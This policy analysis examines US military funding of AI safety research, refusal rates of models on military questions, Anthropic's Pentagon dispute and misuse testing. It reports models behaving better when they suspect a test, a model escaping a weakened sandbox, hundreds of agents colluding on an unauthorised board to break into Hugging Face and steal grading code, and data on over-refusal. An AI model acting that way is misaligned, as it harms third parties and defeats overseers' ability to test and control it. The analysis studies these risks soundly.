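In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". Steerability is close to obedience, and controllability matters for both today's agents and future systems. The reference to constitutional protections gives agencies some basis for research on lawfulness, but a narrow one, because the Constitution does little to protect a foreign family living near a target.

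The order specifies no deadline, lead agency or budget. Several other orders in the same section gave named officials a 120-day deadline. Agencies can spend only what Congress provides, and it is unclear whether Congress has provided anything for this purpose.

The largest relevant programme is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It grew out of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and DARPA announced it on 1 June 2026, four days before President Trump signed NSPM-11, so the memorandum did not create it. AI Forge pays university teams for projects of up to a year on problems that AI companies have little commercial reason to solve.

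DARPA's research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), closely matches the concerns of civilian alignment researchers. It attributes many AI failures to goals that developers specified badly or models learned wrongly. It calls for models that recognize when a situation is beyond their competence and stop to ask for guidance. It also proposes closed environments designed on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy, and seeks groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".

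DARPA drew up the agenda after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. Hegseth issued his strategy memo the same month. Parts of the national security establishment evidently want this research even when its leaders are asking for speed.

The agenda mostly covers obedience and control. None of its 15 research questions is about what a system should do when its operator gives an unlawful order. The second-round challenges on the AI Forge website extend the work on control to how people can keep authority over AI that carries out its own research.

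The project budgets are small. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge (2026) told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. AI Forge then capped the first round at $1.5 million per project, with computing costs separate. DARPA's first request drew nearly 130 responses, but in August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

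Ten AI Forge projects at the first-round limit would cost $15 million. That is less than the £27 million behind the Alignment Project, a civilian research fund. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the fund's first 60 grants. The $15 million is also far less than the Pentagon plans to spend on autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported a request of $54.6 billion for a single group working on them, up from $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. Even that $1 billion would pay for more than 650 AI Forge projects.

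AICRAFT, which DARPA also funded, was much smaller. AE Studio ran it to test whether alignment researchers would make faster progress if somebody else did their engineering. The company planned to choose six researchers by late April 2026 and give each a two-week pilot with at least 60 hours of engineering work. Each researcher would contribute about four hours and receive $1,000. The most promising pilot might then get another three months.

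The six pilots together guaranteed about 360 hours of engineering, or nine working weeks for one person. AE Studio hoped that good results would persuade the government to pay for alignment research on a far larger scale. By early December, neither the company nor DARPA appeared to have announced the pilots' results or whether any received the extension. AE Studio advertises that three government marketplaces have judged its work "awardable". This status makes the work easier for agencies to buy but does not mean any has bought it.

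### Matching software to army medics

DARPA's In the Moment programme has produced the clearest results on whether alignment changes what soldiers do. It deals with decisions with no single right answer, such as which of several wounded people a medic should treat first. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defined trust in the programme as a person's willingness to hand such a decision to an algorithm.

DARPA planned two phases over three and a half years, the first on small-unit triage and the second on mass-casualty events (DARPA, 2022). It hired some companies to measure how experienced people make decisions and others, including Kitware, to build software that makes decisions the same way (DARPA, 2023). The second phase has since switched to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

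In Kitware's system, a language model scores each option against the attributes that matter to a particular person, and a separate statistical step makes the choice. McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested the approach in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* on 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured each person's priorities through triage questions. They then showed participants decisions made by software set to match those priorities, software set to oppose them, and an ordinary baseline model, and asked how much they trusted each one.

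People trusted software more when its decisions resembled their own. When they had to choose between that software and the baseline, they picked it 85 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that alignment has military value, because a tool can only help save lives if medics are willing to use it.

Similarity had only a modest effect on trust, though, explaining about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings (a correlation of about 0.22). The 85 per cent figure comes from forced choices between pieces of software, so it does not measure how often a medic would rather decide alone. It therefore does not show that DARPA is close to its goal of having people delegate 85 per cent of decisions to AI, up from 60 per cent in the first phase.

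One of the attributes, "affiliation focus", also shows how obedience can conflict with lawfulness. It measures how far a person favours patients from their own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which an army treats the wounded, including enemy wounded. Software matched to a medic with a high score would favour the medic's own unit too, and would depart further from the law the more closely it copied the medic.

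Maximising trust is also risky. A medic who trusts software because it reflects their priorities is less likely to notice a mistake that follows from those priorities. Overreliance on AI reportedly contributed to the Minab school strike.

### Models that recognise a test

Trust should rest on testing, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, it misbehaved more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

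By late 2026 the problem had grown. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI also reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Good results are hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened closed environment, and the model used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Help Net Security reported this improvement along with Anthropic's warning that the model's suspicion of tests made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may really have improved a great deal, but the tests cannot show by how much.

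Military testers would need many more trials to assess a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Suppose it detects the test in 96 per cent of trials. A run of 299 clean trials would normally show 99 per cent reliability, but only about 12 of them would then show how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and 12 clean trials support a reliability of just 78 per cent. Getting 299 informative trials would take about 7,500 in all, or two years at ten a day.

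That is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. A commander should still worry, because tests tend to be tidier than combat and a model could probably learn to tell them apart. In its agenda for AI Forge, DARPA recognises the danger and asks for tests that change as models learn to spot them, with sudden disruptions partway through. The test sites that CNAS recommends would help too, though a site realistic enough to fool a frontier model might cost far more than AI Forge has to offer.

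### The break-in at Hugging Face

No commander would tolerate AI agents behaving as a large group did in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

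They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI says five agents later built on the others' work to run commands on its own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. The company called the break-in a "warning shot".

The agents were highly capable, so the episode bears on the difference between unreliability and misalignment. Better hacking skills would have made the episode worse. Knowing that they were being evaluated did not restrain the agents, because the scoring was their target.

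A military cyber command might release several hundred agents against an enemy's air-defence network and score them on how many systems they disable. If the agents treat the score as the goal, they might break into a neutral country's network because its servers record the outages, or tamper with their own side's damage reports. The break-in could bring that country into the war, and the false reports would leave commanders planning around damage that never happened.

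The episode also shows a failure of controllability, as NSPM-11 uses the term. Engineers at a leading AI company had believed that the agents could not talk to each other. Armed forces may have less expertise on hand and less time to investigate, and the enemy would be trying to confuse them.

This incident is the strongest evidence that alignment has military value. It happened outside a contrived scenario, it damaged a third party, and the agents ended up inside their owner's systems. It supports spending on obedience and containment, both terms a commander can understand.

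### Why commanders might still wait

Commanders may neglect alignment research partly because they cannot see the failures it prevents. A general can watch a drone hit a target in snow, but cannot watch alignment research prevent a mutiny by AI agents. Even a good alignment team would struggle to prove its worth to someone choosing this month between its salaries and more interceptors.

Hegseth's January memo, in which he accepted "imperfect alignment", fits that pattern. He did not define alignment, but CNAS points out that the Pentagon's AI office defines it as a measure of whether AI models represent human preferences or values in what they do. If Hegseth meant the same, he was telling officials to accept some misbehaviour in exchange for speed.

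That tradeoff could be sensible for a system that drafts documents but cannot send them. The memo applies the same rule to agents with access to networks or weapons, where the tradeoff's merit depends on how bad the misbehaviour might be. This is harder to judge reliably when models can recognise that they are being tested.

Commanders also have substitutes for alignment. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* argues that a general model might direct the work while narrow, tested tools carry it out. A tool that can only calculate fuel loads, for example, has no opportunity to seek power. The article also recommends that the Pentagon move beyond general "alignment" and approve models for specific uses based on statistical tests in mission conditions.

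This is good advice for many jobs, and an army could follow it quickly. But it gives up much of the advantage of general agents, which is that they can handle tasks nobody foresaw. It also leaves the risk that a misaligned model in charge of well-tested tools will use them for the wrong purpose. In wartime, commanders would be tempted to give the general model more of the work, especially if the enemy seemed to be doing so.

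Armies may also expect AI companies to pay for alignment research. The companies lose customers when an agent cheats at its work, so they already fund a great deal of research on obedience, and the military gets the results when it buys the model. CNAS doubts that this is enough, because the companies compete on visible performance and are reluctant to move scarce staff and computing power to future problems. That doubt applies least to obedience, where faults annoy paying customers now, and most to control of future systems, which neither the companies nor an army at war has much immediate reason to fund.

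### Whether research on obedience serves the other aims

Supporters of military funding argue that obedience comes first, because a developer who cannot make a model pursue a chosen objective cannot make it pursue a lawful one. The methods also overlap. Researchers who learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings can look for disregard for the law as easily as disobedience, and an environment that contains today's agents is a starting point for containing stronger ones. Armies will also build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott might only leave them with worse-behaved systems.

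AI Forge strengthens this argument in one respect. DARPA wants its university projects to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so a civilian developer could use a method the Pentagon paid for.

The opposing argument is that obedience removes a check on bad orders. A person who wants to do something terrible with an army has usually needed many people to go along, and some of them may refuse. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. A perfectly obedient autonomous aircraft would not have intervened, and could have been ordered to join in.

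Automation reduces the number of people who could refuse an unlawful order. Suppose each person in a targeting cell has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the order. A cell of 20 people would carry it out about 36 per cent of the time. An AI that always obeys adds no chance of refusal, so a cell of two people and such an AI would carry it out about 90 per cent of the time. Large cells offer less protection than this suggests, because real people influence each other and a determined commander can replace anyone who objects.

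CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing" among the ways a military model might be misaligned. An army has good reason to fear a model that misreads a lawful operation and sends secret files to a newspaper. But if developers simply train out the tendency to report wrongdoing, they also lose a model that might have told a military lawyer about a real crime. Someone has to decide which reports are appropriate, and developers can't settle that through research on obedience alone. Someone also has to decide which refusals are appropriate, since some military users want to remove refusals that companies train into their models.

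Obedience may also not carry over reliably to more capable systems. CNAS cites experiments in which safety training made a model behave well on prompts similar to those in the training but left it misaligned on other tasks, and others in which planted backdoors survived such training. A method that passes every check today may work only because the model cannot yet evade the people checking. An army that depended on the method would have little desire to look for the point at which it fails.

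How much carries over therefore depends on which work is funded. Tools for inspecting and containing a model help with all three aims, whereas methods for making a model follow one commander's wishes more closely mainly serve that commander. AI Forge funds both kinds of work. Its agenda includes tamper-evident records that let operators trace a failure back through a long chain of an agent's actions. A military investigator could also use these records to establish who approved an unlawful strike, provided the officers under investigation do not control access to those records.

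## Refusals and usage limits that the military wants removed

A commander is likely to see it as a fault if a machine refuses a lawful order or a supplier can forbid an operation. In the allocation model, such features have a negative military payoff. If an AI model's refusals score −2 for the military and 4 for the public, they are worth 2.8 to the funder at the peacetime weight of 0.2 on winning. At the wartime weight of 0.8, they are worth −0.8, so the funder would pay to remove them. Doubling their value to the public would only raise the wartime figure to zero.

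Removing a safety feature sets it back more than neglecting it does. In the earlier example, societal-harm evaluation had no military payoff but still kept 4 per cent of the wartime budget, and a small office can grow again after a war.

### How often models refuse military questions

Developers train models to refuse requests largely based on subject, because a public chatbot cannot verify who is asking. A question about how insurgents build roadside bombs might come from a soldier clearing a road or from an insurgent. On a military network, users have to identify themselves, which removes part of the reason for refusing.

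EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes language models for soldiers, announced plans to measure refusals in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The company asked US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, for realistic, common questions that a model might classify as unsafe. The veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The company then put the questions to 31 public models and used software to sort the replies into answers, refusals and evasions.

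| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The remaining replies were evasions, blanks or statements that the model lacked the information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank replies to about 13 per cent of the questions, probably because a separate filter blocked them. A supplier could switch off such a filter for a military customer much more easily than it could retrain the model.

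Refusals were rare in another test. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The models were far more likely to choose a wrong answer than to refuse, and their average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. DeepSeek R1, the most willing model in EdgeRunner's test, refused some questions in nine of *ARMOR 2025*'s twelve categories.

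The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. EdgeRunner wanted questions that would provoke refusals, whereas Johns and colleagues screened out violent content and asked models to answer with only a letter. Neither test shows how often a model refuses a soldier's ordinary questions. Both used public models, most now at least a year old, rather than versions that suppliers had adapted for government.

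Commanders should perhaps worry more about wrong answers than about refusals. A soldier can see that a model has refused and ask a military lawyer instead, but may not be able to tell a wrong answer about civilian casualties from a right one.

### What removing refusals cost

FitzGerald and colleagues also reduced the refusals of EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter model, which had answered only 3 per cent of the veterans' questions. They then compared several altered versions with the original on other tasks:

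| Veterans' questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |

The first two thirds of the gain lowered test scores only slightly, but the last third lowered them much more. In the version that answered 93 per cent, scores fell by 24 per cent on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, 17 per cent on a test of popular misconceptions and 4 per cent on cyber questions. An army that insisted on an answer to everything would therefore get a less reliable model, with more wrong answers.

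FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the lasting solution is to train military models without this safety data from the start. Their company makes such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. They would keep many other safety behaviours and remove only those that stop soldiers doing their jobs. But the veterans' questions were all legitimate, so the answer rates don't show whether an altered model would still decline an unlawful request.

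Suppliers can also fix particular refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

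### Anthropic's two limits

The best-known dispute over military AI concerned contract terms rather than refusals. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the order from the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

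In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic that it had to accept "all lawful uses" to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI website. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. In a Department of War memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave them 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every new AI contract.

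Mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use.

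Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to keep compromised technology out of sensitive systems. Or he might instead treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

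Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

The war with Iran began a day later, while American forces were still using Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

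OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater". If he was right, the safety layer was an example of relabelling, but he was writing about a rival hours after his company lost a major customer.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin soon issued a preliminary injunction, according to Parloff in the legal website Lawfare. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC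 v. United States Department of War*.

That sentence is direct evidence of how war can weaken a company's limits. The judges only had to decide that wartime was a bad time to interfere, without having to find that the limits were wrong.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company so critical of it. Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

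The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, under which "any person" who might manipulate a product can be a risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant hostile and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

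The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive, since Lin thought the government had punished criticism and the majority thought the government had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had supported the company in court, also warned of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse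 (2026) says the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. In late November the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that military policy should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier could forbid operations that the law allows, a few executives would be making military policy. Those executives might also change their minds. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

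Michael made a practical version of this objection, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been unworkable in the emergencies an army prepares for, because an officer with missiles approaching has no time to make that call.

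Anthropic's best argument is that its limits reflected what its models could do safely. Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On this view, a usage limit is like an aircraft's maximum load, which the maker sets because it knows where the design fails. The buyer's authority to fight a war does not change that limit. Two of the appeals judges made a related point against the company, calling its model "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If commanders cannot predict what a model will do, they also have a reason not to let it kill without a human decision.

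This argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Making a model more reliable would weaken the case against using it in weapons, but would also make it better at tracking millions of people. Amodei's main concern was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover, though he also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. "Any lawful use" offers little protection where the law has a gap. Congress could close that gap, which would answer the democratic objection in a way that a company's contract cannot.

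Democratic control clearly justifies the Pentagon in buying from another company. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. Democratic control less clearly justifies excluding Claude from other companies' work for the department. The majority reasoned that checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could exclude Claude altogether. Henderson worried that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. That would discourage even limits that reflect real technical weaknesses.

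### A ban on interference after delivery

In NSPM-11, the White House forbade companies from disabling or altering a fielded system without government approval. The rule makes sense for security, because an enemy could steal or exploit a shut-off switch meant for the maker, and a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier will withdraw a tool during a battle. But waiting for approval could delay urgent repairs, so the government would need to decide within hours.

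The rule would have changed little about Claude. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Each new version was a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before use.

The appeals court majority replied that the department cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". Even if a company has no control over the model now in use, it decides what the next one will refuse. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models makes this more important, because the department will depend on new choices by the supplier with every update.

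### How nuclear weapons got locks

Nuclear weapons designers had a similar problem, known as "always/never". A weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never explode otherwise. Each safeguard adds a part that might fail. If a lock jams in one weapon out of 1,000, an arsenal of 5,000 loses five on average. A general planning a retaliatory strike can count that loss but not the accidents that the locks prevent.

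Early American bombs had a removable nuclear core, which crews could keep separate until they needed it. By the late 1950s sealed weapons, which were quicker to use but always had the core inside, were replacing them. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation warned of accidental or unauthorised explosions and suggested coded locks, among other measures.

Members of the congressional atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in late 1960. They saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and a lone young American soldier standing guard. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, took the problem to engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts. The engineers showed that an electromechanical lock could keep a weapon from arming until someone entered a code.

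Many officers feared that a lock would fail or that the code would arrive too late. President Kennedy nevertheless ordered locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962, about 18 months after the tour. Other forces took much longer. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this. The Navy's missile submarines could launch without a code from shore until about 1997.

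Efforts to prevent accidental nuclear explosions also met resistance. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. One went through most of its arming steps, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Two more bombers crashed and scattered plutonium, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The Pentagon then tightened its standard, requiring the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to be less than one in a million.

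Sandia's solution combined a "strong link" with a "weak link". The strong link blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a unique signal. The weak link is a part the weapon needs to explode, and is designed to fail in a fire before the strong link does, so a burning weapon becomes a dud. In 1974 Sandia's managers urged the government to refit or retire older weapons that lacked such protection. The armed forces preferred to spend the money on new weapons. Some bombers on alert carried an older missile until 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew it from them after press reports and after the heads of the weapons laboratories warned Congress.

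### Whether AI limits are like nuclear locks

Accident-proofing supports Anthropic's argument about reliability, because engineers who knew how the weapons could fail were right to insist on protections that users considered a nuisance. But the laboratories worked for the government and had no contract that let them forbid a flight, so they had to persuade officials. That took 16 years for the older missile. A war over Taiwan might end long before a similar campaign succeeded.

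The locks support the government's case. They took power away from individual officers and allied forces and kept it with the president. A usage limit gives some of that power to a company, and the president has no code to override it. The locks also did nothing to stop a president from giving a terrible order, which is one thing people hope an AI refusal might do.

The closest AI equivalent would be a refusal that the chain of command could unlock. A targeting model might refuse to plan a strike until it received a code from an authorised commander, and then record who had sent it. This could be useful to the military because it would stop a hijacker or a rogue officer, so commanders might keep it in a war, especially after a near miss. But it would not stop mass surveillance that the president had authorised.

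## Testing for misuse and for harm to society

Misuse evaluation shows an AI company what a model can do, which the company must know before it can decide which requests the model should refuse. A government at war has its own reasons to find out whether a chatbot could help a saboteur, but much weaker reasons to find out whom its own systems harm. Predictions of wartime cuts still tend to list misuse evaluation and societal-harm evaluation together.

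### What a misuse evaluation measures

In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), Biden (2024) told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test at least two leading models before release, if their makers agreed. The testers had to assess each model's ability to aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts by itself. Testers call the extra ability a model gives its user "uplift".

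The cheaper biological tests are sets of hard practical questions, such as why a cell culture keeps dying. Testers compare the model's score with that of trained virologists. The more expensive tests are trials in which two groups of novices attempt the same harmless laboratory task, and only one group may use the model. If 5 of 50 people succeed without it and 15 of 50 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate.

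A trial of that size can detect only a large effect. Suppose 1 novice in 100 would succeed alone and 2 in 100 with the model. Testers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Chemical evaluations follow the same pattern but cover different steps, from obtaining ingredients to handling the product safely.

Cyber evaluations are more direct because testers can let the model attack a copy of a real network and count the steps it completes. This harms no one as long as the model stays isolated from outside systems, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not.

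Testers also have to decide which version of the model to examine. Biden told the Energy Department, which led the work on nuclear and radiological risks, to test a model both as supplied and after changes that might improve its performance. The first test shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and the second comes closer to showing what someone who stole the weights could get.

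### The case for more misuse testing in a war

During a war over Taiwan, a Chinese agent in California might ask a public chatbot for help shutting down a port that loads ships for the Pacific. The maker would need a misuse evaluation to know in advance whether the chatbot could help. If China stole the model's weights, the government would want the same results to know what China had gained.

Recent attacks make the threat easy to believe. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. AI probably played a part in many of the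 breaches. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

These attacks are weaker evidence for misuse testing than they first appear. The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Testing a new American model doesn't remove an open model that people have already downloaded. The agency also thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Tests of the newest models are useful mainly as a warning. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so defenders who learn what a closed model can do have that long to prepare.

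The allocation model has so far left out misuse evaluation. Suppose it has a public payoff of 8, the same as alignment. If the military scores it at 2, its share of the safety budget falls from about 26 per cent in peace to 14 per cent in war. If the military scores it at 8, the same as reliability, its share stays at about 29 per cent. Misuse evaluation therefore keeps its share only if commanders value it almost as highly as reliability work. They might do so because they fear sabotage, but also because they are interested in the models as weapons.

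### When the test measures a weapon

A finding that a model can break into a power company's network is a warning to the company, but a military cyber command would welcome it because the model could be used in attacks. A wartime government could keep funding the same experiments, or even spend more on them, while using the results mainly to choose its own weapons.

Biden's NSM-25 ordered a plan for classified chemical and biological evaluations, with safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for "offensive capability development". Earlier secret projects had raised similar suspicions. Around 1999 a Pentagon agency had a small team build a germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The team made only harmless bacteria. When the New York Times revealed this and other secret projects in 2001, officials called them defensive,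 but some arms-control experts thought they came close to breaking the treaty that bans biological weapons. If Chinese intelligence officers discovered secret American tests of AI and germs during a war, they would probably assume the tests were part of a weapons program.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so if it keeps its word, it has no offensive use for the results of biological tests. But it does have a military command that attacks enemy networks, so cyber tests are more likely than biological ones to continue during a war and to turn into weapons assessments.

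Secrecy would also reduce their value to the public. The Washington Post reported that the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years to break into foreign computers without telling Microsoft. The agency disclosed the flaw after losing control of the tool that exploited it, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 unpatched computers, including many in British hospitals. A wartime government with an AI model that finds such flaws quickly would have many more of them to keep secret.

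Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute had to give developers feedback on the risks it found, with any suggested remedies, before they released a model. The published text of NSPM-11 has no such requirement and does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The White House also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, which may cover these weapons. The NSA's secret reviews of unreleased models show that the government still tests for misuse, though mostly out of public view.

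### A less restricted model for vetted users

AI companies can keep safeguards for the public while giving specialists more freedom. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic needs misuse evaluations to decide which abilities to withhold from the general version.

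This arrangement makes misuse testing more likely to continue during a war. An army could use the less restricted version without asking the company to remove protections from the version everyone else uses, so commanders would have less reason to oppose the tests.

But it depends on keeping the vetted group small. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting its access leak. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. A war would bring many new applicants, including defence contractors, hospitals, power companies and allied governments. Most would have good reasons for wanting access and would want it quickly.

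### What NSPM-11 kept and dropped

Biden's memorandum came with a rulebook for national security agencies, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered most uses of AI except autonomous weapons, which had their own directive. It banned some uses. For others, called "high-impact", an agency had to weigh benefits against risks in writing, check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

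Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in June 2026. The two sets of rules differ most on procedure:

| Subject | Biden's rules, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Ban on unlawfully disadvantaging people for race, sex, religion and other traits; tests for gaps in accuracy between groups | Ban on "ideological bias"; no mention of race, sex or religion |
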